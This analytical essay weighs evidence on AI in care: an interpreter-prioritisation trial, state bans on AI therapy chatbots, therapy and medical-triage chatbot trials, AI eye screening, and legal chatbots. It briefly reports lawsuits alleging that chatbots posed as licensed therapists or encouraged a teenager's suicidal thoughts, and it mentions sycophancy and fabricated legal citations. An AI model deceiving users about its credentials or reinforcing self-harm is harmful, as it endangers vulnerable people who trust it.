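*Harnessing health information technology to promote equitable care* (Strechen, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial, designed at the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, of software that looks for the patients who most need an in-person interpreter. More than 9,000 patients a year who prefer a language other than English are admitted to the clinic's hospitals, and only 14% to 16% of them see an in-person interpreter at any point in their stay. Others may get one by phone or video.

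The software reads the hospital's records and gives each of these patients a complexity score. The score is based on a machine-learning estimate of the need for palliative care, along with the length of stay, the level of care, procedures and clinical notes. A score of nine or more counts as severe. Each weekday at 7 a.m., a member of the research team checks the list, ranks it from most to least complex, and sends it to the interpreting department. A coordinator there then messages the patient's nurse with the number to call for an interpreter. If there are too few interpreters, the patients with the highest scores get one first.

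The trial covers 35 hospital units. All start with usual care, and a new group of seven switches to the software every 60 days, in random order, until every unit has it. This stepped-wedge design lets researchers compare units that have switched with units that haven't, and each unit with its own earlier record. They planned to measure how many complex patients saw an in-person interpreter and how soon after admission. The trial was due to end in June 2024, but its results do not seem to be out yet.

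Software used this way makes much safer mistakes than an AI interpreter does. If it ranks a patient too high, an interpreter makes an unnecessary trip, and if it misses a patient, she gets the care she would have had anyway. Neither mistake results in a patient hearing the wrong dose. The trial measures only the use of interpreters, so it won't show whether patients come to less harm. The nurse still has to respond to the message and arrange a time. A list that goes out at 7 a.m. on weekdays would not help a woman who arrives on a Saturday night, when the hospital may have no interpreter on site.

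## Therapy chatbots where there is no therapist

Several US states have banned AI therapists outright, whereas it is still unclear whether the federal interpreting rule forbids the app on the doctor's phone. If a man in Peoria, Illinois, becomes depressed in January and no therapist can see him until April, no company may offer him an AI therapist in the meantime, however good its software is.

### What Illinois forbids

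The ban comes from the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, which took effect on 1 August 2025. It prohibits any person or company from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through "Internet-based artificial intelligence", unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state can impose fines of up to 10,000 dollars per violation, depending on the degree of harm.

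Licensed therapists may use AI for office work such as scheduling and billing, and for supporting tasks such as writing up notes or finding referrals. If the software works from a recording or transcript of a session, the therapist must explain its purpose in writing and get the client's explicit consent, and agreeing to general terms of use doesn't count. The therapist may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, detect a client's emotions, or communicate therapeutically with a client. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it.

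Human review works much better here than in live interpreting, because the therapist can read the draft in her own language and a treatment plan can usually wait a day. But Illinois's ban on direct conversation still applies when a therapist reads every chatbot message.

The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that are not presented as therapy, but it makes no exception for people who cannot find a therapist. While he waits, the man in Peoria can lawfully turn to a priest, a workbook, or a volunteer who has had depression. As in the interpreting rule, untrained people have a clearer legal position than software.

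### Other states

*State Laws on AI Therapy and Mental-Health Chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey published by the app maker Veisund, shows how much the states' approaches differ.

| State | In force from | Approach | Maximum penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | 7 May 2025 | Allows mental health chatbots that disclose they are AI; companies may not sell what users type | $2,500 |
| Nevada | 1 July 2025 | Bans AI that companies present as a therapist or specifically program to do a therapist's work | $15,000 |
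| Illinois | 1 August 2025 | Bans therapy that a licensed professional does not conduct | $10,000 |
| Rhode Island | 22 June 2026 | Follows Illinois almost word for word | No amount stated |
| Tennessee | 1 July 2026 | Bans advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 |

Vermont passed its own ban in June 2026. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) also lists Maine and Colorado, whose ban took effect on 12 August. Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026) counts seven states, including Tennessee, although Moen describes Tennessee's law as a single sentence on advertising. California's legislature passed a bill restricting how therapists use AI, by 40 votes to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026).

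The most common reason legislators give for these laws is deception. Barbara Hernandez, an Illinois representative, compared a therapy chatbot to someone with no medical training who poses as a doctor and diagnoses a patient's stomach pain (Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Barbara Hernandez backs AI healthcare reform bill*, 2025). The bill's sponsor, Bob Morgan, also objected to bots "pretending to be a therapist" (quoted in Marketplace's *New Illinois law restricts use of AI in psychotherapy*, 2025). The American Psychological Association (APA) had already urged the Federal Trade Commission to investigate chatbots that pose as trained therapists. Vaile Wright, who directs the APA's work on health care innovation, told Marketplace that she would prefer a federal approach because uniform, more specific rules could lead to better outcomes.

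Others worry about the quality of the help. Joy Alafia, who heads California's association of marriage and family therapists, says in a press release from Senator Padilla's office that the technology can miss emotional cues, worsen psychotic episodes, or simply agree with a client who needs guidance. Her members compete with the software, but researchers can test for these failures. According to the Ohio House's *Lawmakers advance new limits on mental health chatbots*, a Virginia legislator pointed to the suicides of teenagers who had used chatbots that weren't designed for therapy. Those deaths are a reason for concern about chatbots, but a ban on therapy products would not have covered the ones the teenagers used.

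Hernandez's comparison assumes that the patient could have seen a real doctor. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* assumes instead that residents stand to lose safe and effective AI treatment. The first assumption depends on how many people can get a therapist, and the second on how well the chatbots work.

### People without a therapist

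About 61 million American adults had a mental illness in 2024, according to the federal government's annual survey on drug use and health, and only about half of them received any treatment. Nicholas Jacobson, a researcher at Dartmouth College, estimates that there are 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Nearly a third of Californians live in areas short of providers, according to the office of Senator Padilla, who sponsored the vetoed California bill.

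Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, cite estimates that only 23% of people with depression in high-income countries get minimally adequate treatment, and that waits for mental health services average more than three months. A fair comparison for a chatbot therefore includes inadequate human care as well as no care.

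Kuta and colleagues also cite an estimate that 58% of people with clinical-level problems never seek professional help. Some think they don't need it, some want to manage alone, and some are too busy. Training more therapists would not reach many of them, just as round-the-clock telephone interpreters did little for patients whose doctors never used the service. A chatbot might reach them, because people disclose more when they think they are talking to a computer. But someone who doesn't want treatment loses less from a ban than the man in Peoria, who does.

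### The Therabot trial

Jacobson, the psychiatrist Michael Heinz and their colleagues ran the first randomised trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot and published it in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes 210 participants who had depression or generalised anxiety, or were at risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly gave 106 access to the chatbot, Therabot, and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Therabot prompted users for four weeks, and for the next four weeks users had to start the conversation themselves. They used it for about six hours on average, roughly the length of eight therapy sessions.

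Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% in the eating disorder group. Jacobson calls the results comparable to gold-standard outpatient therapy, but the trial had no group treated by therapists.

The 51% also overstates what Therabot achieved. On a 27-point depression questionnaire, users' scores fell by an average of 7.9 points over eight weeks, while scores for people on the waiting list fell by 4.2. Depression often eases by itself, and people tend to join a trial when they feel unusually bad, so Therabot's own contribution was about 3.7 points, a little under half of its users' improvement. That is still a large effect for a cheap treatment. Nearly 75% of the users were receiving no other treatment, so most of them resembled the people whom supporters of chatbots have in mind.

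Staff read the conversations and intervened 15 times over a safety concern, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. That is 28 interventions for 106 people in eight weeks. At the same rate, a product with 100,000 users would need about 26,000 over the same period. The trial therefore tested a chatbot together with its staff, and an unsupervised version might do worse. Heinz himself said that no generative AI agent was ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health, and Illinois forbids both the supervised and unsupervised versions.

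### Why a waiting list can flatter a treatment

For the man in Peoria, a waiting-list control group is close to the real alternative, because he is on a waiting list. But people in a trial's control group differ from people who are just untreated. In *Efficacy of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Intervention for Adults With Anxiety and Depression*, a trial of a program from the meditation company Headspace, researchers told the control group to keep to their usual routines and promised them the program as soon as the study ended. Someone who expects help in six weeks has a reason to put off joining a support group or calling a doctor. She also knows she has not been treated yet, and may rate her mood lower because of it.

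In 2014, Toshiaki Furukawa and colleagues combined 49 trials of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits, for depression. People on waiting lists did worse than people who received no treatment and were not promised any, so waiting-list trials may overstate how much a chatbot helps people who have no therapist to wait for. As a hypothetical example, suppose depressed people improve by four points if left alone, three on a waiting list and eight with a chatbot. A waiting-list trial would show a benefit of five points, but the chatbot would add only four for someone who was not waiting for treatment.

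The bias is smaller where people really are waiting. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* reports a trial of patients already on the waiting lists of three National Health Service (NHS) therapy services in London. Researchers gave two thirds of them the chatbot Wysa for 12 weeks, and all of them continued with standard care. If waiting discourages patients from helping themselves, it discourages the control group and ordinary NHS patients alike. The trial therefore measures what a chatbot adds for patients on a waiting list, but not for people who never asked for therapy.

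Control groups can also be unrealistic because of what participants are forbidden to do. Kuta and colleagues told their control group not to use any chatbot for psychological help, but outside a trial, many people who cannot get therapy would use ChatGPT.

### Chatbots against workbooks, other software and therapists

*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* compared a generative AI app with digital workbooks, which Illinois permits. For six weeks, 540 American adults with raised anxiety or depression scores used one or the other. People used the app more, but symptoms fell by about the same amount in both groups. If that holds generally, someone who would complete a workbook loses little from a ban. The app may matter more for people who would give up on the workbook. A trial of motivated volunteers probably includes fewer such people than a waiting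 list.

Kuta and colleagues randomly assigned 147 adults, none in psychiatric treatment, to a therapy app, ChatGPT, or no intervention. The first two groups were asked to have nine conversations over three weeks. Compared with the control group, depression scores on one questionnaire fell by 0.47 standard deviations with the therapy app and 0.44 with ChatGPT, conventionally a small to medium effect. On a second depression questionnaire, and for anxiety and wellbeing, neither differed significantly from no treatment. The trial was too small to show that the two were equivalent, and only 39% of the therapy app group completed every session. Still, there was no sign that a product built for therapy works better than the general chatbot that people in Illinois can still use. Participants were recruited through an app with the same parent company as the therapy product, so an interest in a favourable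 result would not explain why the product and ChatGPT performed similarly.

Two 2026 trials compared AI with people. In one, Shoshani and colleagues at Reichman University in Israel compared a 12-week AI platform with face-to-face group therapy for distressed university students. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports lower anxiety with the AI after 12 weeks. Baranwal's *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students* (2026) calls the gains modest and notes that students reported their own symptoms. Group therapy is a weaker comparison than weekly individual therapy, and students may be unusually comfortable with software.

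The second trial concerned social anxiety. Therapist-supported online CBT already works for it, but therapists' time limits how many people can take part. Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) reports that symptoms fell almost as much when AI gave participants their feedback as when a human did, although participants had expected more from a human. The AI worked within a fixed course that human experts had designed, which is easier than open-ended therapy. An Illinois therapist could still copy part of this by having AI draft recommendations and approving them herself.

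Trials without strong results get less attention but matter as much for policy. Yesil (2026), in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, reports that giving new and expectant mothers access to a generative AI chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression over a full year. Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, adds that about one woman in eight has depressive symptoms around the time of birth. If the trial enrolled mothers generally, most had few symptoms to begin with, so the result is weak evidence about those who were ill. It does show that offering a chatbot to a large population may have no measurable effect.

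*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, a meta-analysis, found a reduction in depression of 0.40 standard deviations across ten studies with 1,301 participants, but almost no effect on anxiety (0.03) across eight studies. Another review, summarised in Yesil's *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (2026), also found modest gains for depression, but the trials were too weak to show that the technology itself caused them. The benefits may also fade. An earlier review, cited in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026), found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety three months later.

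For a depressed person with no other help, a chatbot probably provides a modest short-term benefit. The evidence for people with anxiety is much weaker, despite good results in individual trials.

### Harm, and what would have happened anyway

Rare, severe harm could still outweigh a benefit of that size. Alexander Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots and listed 22 types of harm, according to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026). They concluded that it was still unclear how often problems such as bias and sycophancy (agreeing with users too readily) occur and how they affect users.

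The best-known cases come from lawsuits. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in 2024, a mother blamed a companion chatbot for the death of her 14-year-old son. Her allegations included that it had posed as a licensed psychotherapist. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, parents alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their 16-year-old son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI replied that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Much of that dispute is about what would have happened without the chatbot.

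In 2025 a team led by Ryan McBain at RAND, a research institute, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous, but the chatbots did not reliably distinguish between intermediate levels of risk. The companies have since replaced those models. Answering single questions is also easier than handling weeks of conversation with someone whose despair builds slowly.

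Evidence on dependence is harder to interpret. Therabot's users often started conversations themselves, and Jacobson said they almost treated the software "like a friend". He counts this bond as a strength, since trust between patient and therapist is essential to successful therapy. But a bond with software might also replace time with friends. In a four-week trial with 981 adults, researchers at MIT and OpenAI found that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers did not randomly assign how much people used it, so lonely people may have chosen to talk to it more.

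A death after a conversation with a chatbot does not by itself show that the chatbot contributed. The World Health Organization's estimates imply about nine suicides a year for every 100,000 people worldwide. Among 100 million chatbot users at average risk, about 9,000 would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. If 9,200 died, the chatbot might have caused 200 deaths, or it might have caused 500 and prevented 300. Lawsuits could reveal some of the deaths it caused, but nobody can identify the people who would have died without it.

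A randomised trial could in principle separate the two, but detecting a rise in suicides from 10 to 15 per 100,000 a year with the usual statistical standards would take nearly 800,000 people in each group. A trial that measured severe suicidal thoughts or emergency visits could be much smaller, because these are far more common.

A company could also test a new response to suicidal messages by giving it to a random half of its users and, with consent, linking all users' accounts to hospital records. The difference in emergency visits between the two halves would show how much the response mattered. Comparing heavy users with light users would mislead, because people turn to chatbots when they feel worse, so heavy use would accompany bad weeks even if the chatbot helped. Dartmouth reports that conversations with Therabot became more frequent at times associated with being unwell, such as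 the middle of the night.

### What changes when a state bans AI therapy

Many people already use general chatbots for emotional support. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) cites surveys that place them among the most commonly used mental health resources for American adolescents, young adults and adults with a diagnosis. In a national survey published by McBain and colleagues in 2025, about 13% of people aged 12 to 21 had used generative AI for mental health advice. *A Conditional Companion* (2026) examines how people in the UK with mental health conditions use such software to manage everyday feelings and where they find it falls short of human care.

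Nevada's ban covers systems that a company has "specifically programmed" for mental health care, which does not describe a general chatbot. Illinois defines therapy more broadly, to include any service to "improve" someone's mental health. But its law exempts self-help resources that do not claim to offer therapy, and limits its definition of therapeutic communication to clinical and professional settings. General chatbots therefore probably remain legal, and the state would struggle to remove them from people's phones anyway.

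So the man in Peoria probably ends up with ChatGPT. A ban denies him a product whose maker might have tested it on depressed people and employed staff to read alarming messages. *Illinois follows Nevada prohibiting certain uses of chatbots* criticises the bans for covering even models whose developers have shown that they behave in line with accepted clinical practice. But the loss may be small, because few products on sale have evidence or staff like Therabot's, and in Kuta and colleagues' trial ChatGPT did about as well as the specialised app.

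Companies can also stay on the market by changing their wording. The chatbot company Earkick at first avoided the word "therapist". It adopted the word after users began using it in reviews, so that people searching for therapy would find the app. It dropped the word again as states began to act. The company told Newsday that the Illinois law was still "very muddy" and had not limited access there. If only the wording changed, the law has affected what users believe about the app but not their conversations with it.

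Defenders of the bans can reply that changing what people believe matters a good deal. CalMatters' *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice* (2026) describes a chatbot character called "Psychologist" that claims expertise in empathy and active listening. A depressed person who believes he has found a psychologist may stop looking for one, and may follow advice he would have questioned from a search engine. False claims also attract the people least able to judge the answers. Like patients given a fluent mistranslation, they have no obvious reason to doubt what they are told.

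This is a strong reason to forbid the claim, and Tennessee's law does little more than that. But that reason does not justify forbidding a therapist to supervise a chatbot that everyone involved knows is software. To justify that ban, Illinois would need evidence that supervised chatbots harm patients or that clinics would use them to replace therapists. The fear of replacement is reasonable, since an insurer could save money by offering a chatbot before it paid for a therapist. The break-even condition for interpreting applies here too. But a state could address this directly by prohibiting insurers from counting a chatbot as therapy when they decide what to cover.

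Rules that apply to every chatbot address more of the harm in the lawsuits. Moen counts twelve laws in eleven states that require companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. California went further in September 2026. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), a new law requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots and lets children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, sue. Utah gives makers of mental health chatbots an incentive to plan for safety by letting a company that has filed a safety policy with the state use it as a legal defence.

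Researchers could eventually use differences between states to test whether the bans help. Illinois, Rhode Island and Colorado adopted theirs at different times, while Utah chose to permit and regulate therapy chatbots. Researchers could compare emergency visits for self-harm and waiting times for therapy before and after each law, using neighbouring states as controls. They would also have to survey how people used chatbots, because if Illinois residents switched to general ones, similar rates of self-harm would be weak evidence about the risk of AI therapy.

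## Health advice, eye screening and legal help

Most trials of therapy chatbots compared them with a waiting list. Supporters of AI ask for a comparison with what people would otherwise use. A team led from the University of Oxford made that comparison for everyday medical problems and found that chatbots did no better than whatever people would have used at home.

### What people do with a chatbot's medical knowledge

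In autumn 2024, Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised study of 1,298 adults living in the UK. They first posted the results in 2025 and published them in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about problems that might arise at home and agreed unanimously on the best next step in each. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema on a Friday night. Participants chose between five next steps, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Four other doctors had separately listed the conditions that fitted each scenario.

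The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models or to a control group. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. People in the control group could use any source they normally would, and most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site, usually the NHS website. Each group gave 600 answers.

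Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table compares those results with what the models told participants.

| Model | Alone: named a relevant condition | Alone: chose the right next step | With a participant: mentioned a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

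Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds were 1.76 times as high, which puts its rate at a little under half. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do next, which matters more to a patient's health. Overall, 43% of those choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. People tended to treat problems as less urgent than they were, with or without a chatbot.

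The right answer got lost at two points, the first being what people told the model. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message left out important information. Two people with the headache scenario sent GPT-4o very similar messages about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o recommended emergency care. It advised the other to lie down in a dark room. The scenario described bleeding around the brain, and a doctor would have asked how the headache started.

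The second loss came after the model had given the right answer. Relevant conditions came up in about two thirds of the conversations, but participants left them out of their final answers in about half of those conversations or more. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of these were right. People without medical training had little basis for choosing between them.

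The participants were acting, which could bias the results either way. A real patient doesn't have to find her symptoms in a written description, so she might report them more fully, but she might also be too frightened to think clearly. The scenarios covered common conditions, for which the NHS website is very good. Someone who has a rare disease or reads little English might gain more from a chatbot.

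The control group is also out of date. AI summaries at the top of search results were still uncommon in 2024, so its members mostly read what people had written. People who use a search engine today often read an AI's answer first, so if a new study let its control group use their normal sources, they would get some of their information from AI too.

### What researchers have tested since

The three models in the Oxford study are older and know less medicine than current ones, but they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they worked alone, so a lack of knowledge wasn't the main problem. Neither scores on medical exam questions nor tests with simulated patients predicted how well people did with a model. A language model playing the patient named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and it did well on different scenarios than real people did.

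Even so, much of the research on 2026 models has tested them without human participants. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 case descriptions and varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms. Each of the 960 answers they collected had to be one of four letters, from A for monitoring at home to D for the emergency department. In 33 of 64 answers about clear emergencies (51.6%), the system recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

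Those 64 answers covered only two medical problems, an asthma attack (28 of the 33 errors) and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The system never made this mistake in 128 further answers about textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis. The result shows a serious weakness in cases where the danger lies in how an illness is developing, but it doesn't mean that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies.

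The answer format may also explain part of the failure. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with an emergency asthma case. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models were right at most 24% of the time when they had to pick a lettered option, and every time when they could answer in their own words. Two Claude models did not have this problem. Across all the cases, the format mattered much less. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that six leading models gave an acceptable answer to the original prompts 81.8% of the time with lettered options and 80.6% in free text.

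Newer models make fewer such errors, but their error rates vary. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on questions about breathing problems. For high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough 8% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. None of these tests included people without a chatbot. Suppose, with invented figures, that a triage nurse underrates 2% of dangerous symptoms and a worried man at home underrates 30%. A system that underrates 8% would then be worse than the nurse but better than the man on his own. The Oxford participants tended to underrate problems, which suggests that the true figure for people at home is not small.

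*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to five versions of an AI agent. Four versions drew out more information before settling on a diagnosis, and they were about 28% more accurate on average than the fifth, which let the user lead the conversation. For 517 users who reported a clinician's diagnosis, the researchers had other clinicians read the conversations and list up to five possible conditions. The AI's lists included the right condition significantly more often than the clinicians' lists did.

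This supports the Oxford team's first explanation, since a chatbot that asks questions recovers some of what people leave out. The clinicians were at a disadvantage because they worked from a conversation they could not steer. The study also scored the AI's list of diagnoses, not what users concluded or did next, which is where the second loss occurred. Every participant had an AI agent, so the results can't show whether any version was better than a search engine.

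The same limit applies to *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), in which Google offered 5,960 American adults one of three AI versions to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. People who used the two structured versions were more likely to feel prepared than those who used a basic chatbot. Participants answered the survey right after the conversation, so it doesn't show whether their appointments went better. Since everyone was offered AI, the study also doesn't show whether a printed list of questions would have helped as much.

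One large trial made the comparison that the others leave out. Researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China randomly assigned people to use either the DeepSeek chatbot or a search engine to diagnose common illnesses and decide what care they needed. According to the registry entry in AI Analytics' *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, 6,360 people took part and the trial ended in July 2025. Its results don't seem to be out. A trial now recruiting at Lahore University of Management Sciences, listed in Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, tests whether a chatbot designed to fix the two losses does better than an ordinary one.

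Many people who ask a chatbot about their health could probably have seen a doctor. Among Americans who had used AI for health advice, KFF found that 19% gave the cost of care as a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular doctor or could not get an appointment. The first figure was 32% among users with incomes under $40,000, and the second was 38% among users under 30. The Oxford control group is a fair picture of the alternative for these people, but perhaps not for the rest. KFF also reports that many users did not follow up with a health professional, and some of them may have skipped an appointment because the chatbot reassured them.

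### An eye test in the diabetes clinic

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Early treatment can often prevent this blindness, but people with diabetes first need an eye exam, usually at a separate appointment with an eye specialist, and many never go.

Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, compared AI screening with referral to an eye specialist in a trial called ACCESS. They recruited 164 people aged 8 to 21 at two diabetes clinics in Baltimore. None had known eye disease, and none had had a diabetic eye exam in the previous six months. In the AI group, staff photographed each patient's retinas during the clinic visit, and software called IDx-DR reported within a minute whether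 the patient had eye disease that needed a specialist. The control group got the referral, a scripted explanation of why the exam mattered, and a handout on how to arrange it.

All 81 people in the AI group completed an eye exam. In the control group, 18 of 82 (22%) did so within six months. The AI group had the exam on the spot, minutes after agreeing to take part, which makes its 100% rate less remarkable. The control group's rate is more informative because it shows how few people went even after staff had explained the exam and given them instructions.

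The software flagged 25 of the 81 patients in the AI group, and 16 of those 25 (64%) then saw an eye specialist, compared with 22% of the control group. The 64% covers only patients with a worrying result, while the 22% covers everyone who got a referral. Of all the patients in the AI group, 20% saw a specialist, about the same as in the control group. The AI changed which patients saw a specialist but did not send more of them. None of the 18 control patients who attended had eye disease.

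Many of the AI's warnings were false alarms. A retina specialist checked all the photographs and found that the software had caught every case of disease but had cleared only 78.9% of the healthy patients, which implies that about 15 of the 25 patients it flagged did not have disease. The specialist's check was also a safety measure, because the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised IDx-DR only for adults, so the trial did not test the software entirely by itself. One of the study's authors is affiliated with the company that makes the software.

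### Why a weaker test can find more disease

Suppose that 1,000 young people with diabetes need an eye exam and that 100 of them have eye disease. An eye specialist detects 95% of disease (an assumed figure) but sees only the people who turn up. The AI examines everyone. It detects 85.7% of disease and wrongly flags 20.7% of people without it, as in an earlier study of young patients by Wolf and colleagues. As in ACCESS, 64% of the people it flags go on to see a specialist. People with and without eye disease are equally likely to attend.

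| | Referral, 22% attend | Referral, 60% attend | AI exam in the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People examined | 220 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Cases of disease detected | 21 | 57 | 86 |
| People with detected disease who see a specialist | 21 | 57 | 55 |
| Healthy people who see a specialist | 198 | 540 | 119 |

With 22% attendance at the specialist exam, the AI detects four times as many cases as the specialist, although it performs worse on each exam. The specialist misses 79 cases, nearly all of them in people who never came. Even though some flagged patients don't follow up, the AI gets more than twice as many people with disease to a specialist, and it uses fewer specialist appointments. Its main drawback is that 14 people with disease leave the clinic believing their eyes are healthy.

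The middle column uses the attendance that Wolf and colleagues expected when they planned the trial. They had seen 49% in an earlier study and thought better education would raise it to about 60%. At that rate, referral would have got slightly more people with disease to a specialist than the AI did. Specialists who studied these patients overestimated attendance by a factor of nearly three, and the case for the AI depends on attendance being much lower than they expected.

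The 22% may also be too low for other purposes. It covers only six months, and 79% of the participants had had an eye exam at some point. More would probably go over a full year, or in a clinic that booked the specialist's appointment for its patients.

Part of the benefit comes from having the camera in the clinic, and a person could read the photographs remotely. Wolf and colleagues did not test remote reading but recommend that future studies do. A trial in Rwanda, described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, comes closer to isolating what the software adds. Among 275 patients who needed a referral, 51.5% of those who got the AI's result immediately took up the referral, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human to grade their photographs. Requiring a human to read every photograph before the patient gets a result would therefore reduce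 the number of patients who take up referrals, unless the reader could answer within minutes.

Evidence from elsewhere supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a meta-analysis of six studies, includes an American study in which 35.5% of patients followed up within three months when AI assisted the human graders, compared with 12% without it. That study was not randomized, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

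AI is better suited to eye screening than to medical interpreting. The screening software has one task, and a specialist examines the patients it flags before anyone treats them. If an interpreting app mistranslates a sentence, the doctor may act on the error immediately.

### Legal problems without a lawyer

Americans have no general right to a lawyer in civil cases, such as evictions, debt claims and custody disputes. *The Justice Gap Report* (2022), from the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid for people on low incomes, found that low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. It was based on a survey of about 5,000 adults. The corporation's *2017 Justice Gap Report* (2017) put the figure at 86%. *2022 Justice Gap Report* (2022), a summary by the legal aid group PSLS, reports that 74% of low-income households had at least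 one such problem over the previous year and 39% had five or more.

Among people who did not seek legal help for a problem, 46% cited worries about cost, and 53% of all low-income Americans doubted they could find a lawyer they could afford. So most people with these problems face them alone, and the real alternative to a legal chatbot looks even worse than the alternative to an AI interpreter. But the 92% figure combines people who got some help with people who got none. It also counts problems rather than results, so it does not show how many of these people lost a case they would have won with a lawyer.

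State laws allow only licensed lawyers to practise law, and practising without a licence can be a crime. Courts generally distinguish legal information from legal advice. A court clerk may tell a tenant which form to use to answer an eviction claim and when it is due, but telling her which defence to use, given her lease and her broken boiler, is advice. The tenant may represent herself, but an unlicensed neighbour may not advise her in this way, even if the neighbour is knowledgeable. Electrician licensing similarly let a householder do his own wiring but not hire an unlicensed helper.

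The rules also restrict free help from people. The charity Upsolve wanted to train New Yorkers who were not lawyers, including a pastor, to advise people sued over debts on how to fill in a one-page form. In 2022 a federal judge stopped the state from enforcing its rules against the programme, but an appeals court overturned that order in September 2025. Unlike a general chatbot, Upsolve's volunteers would have had training and narrow limits on their advice.

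These rules apply less clearly to software, because legislators wrote them for people. In 2025, New York legislators proposed making chatbot owners liable when their products give advice that only a licensed professional may give, including legal and medical advice. Regulators have also used consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its service was as good as a human lawyer's, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. The action targeted the advertising claim, so the company could still offer software that it described honestly.

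Invented citations are the best-known danger of legal AI. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm 5,000 dollars for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. People without lawyers have paid more. In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), a Missouri appeals court found that only two of the 24 cases cited by a man representing himself were real, and ordered him to pay 10,000 dollars towards his opponent's costs. He said he had hired someone online who claimed to be a lawyer, so his case involved both the kind of unlicensed helper the rules are meant to stop and AI software, which they did not foresee.

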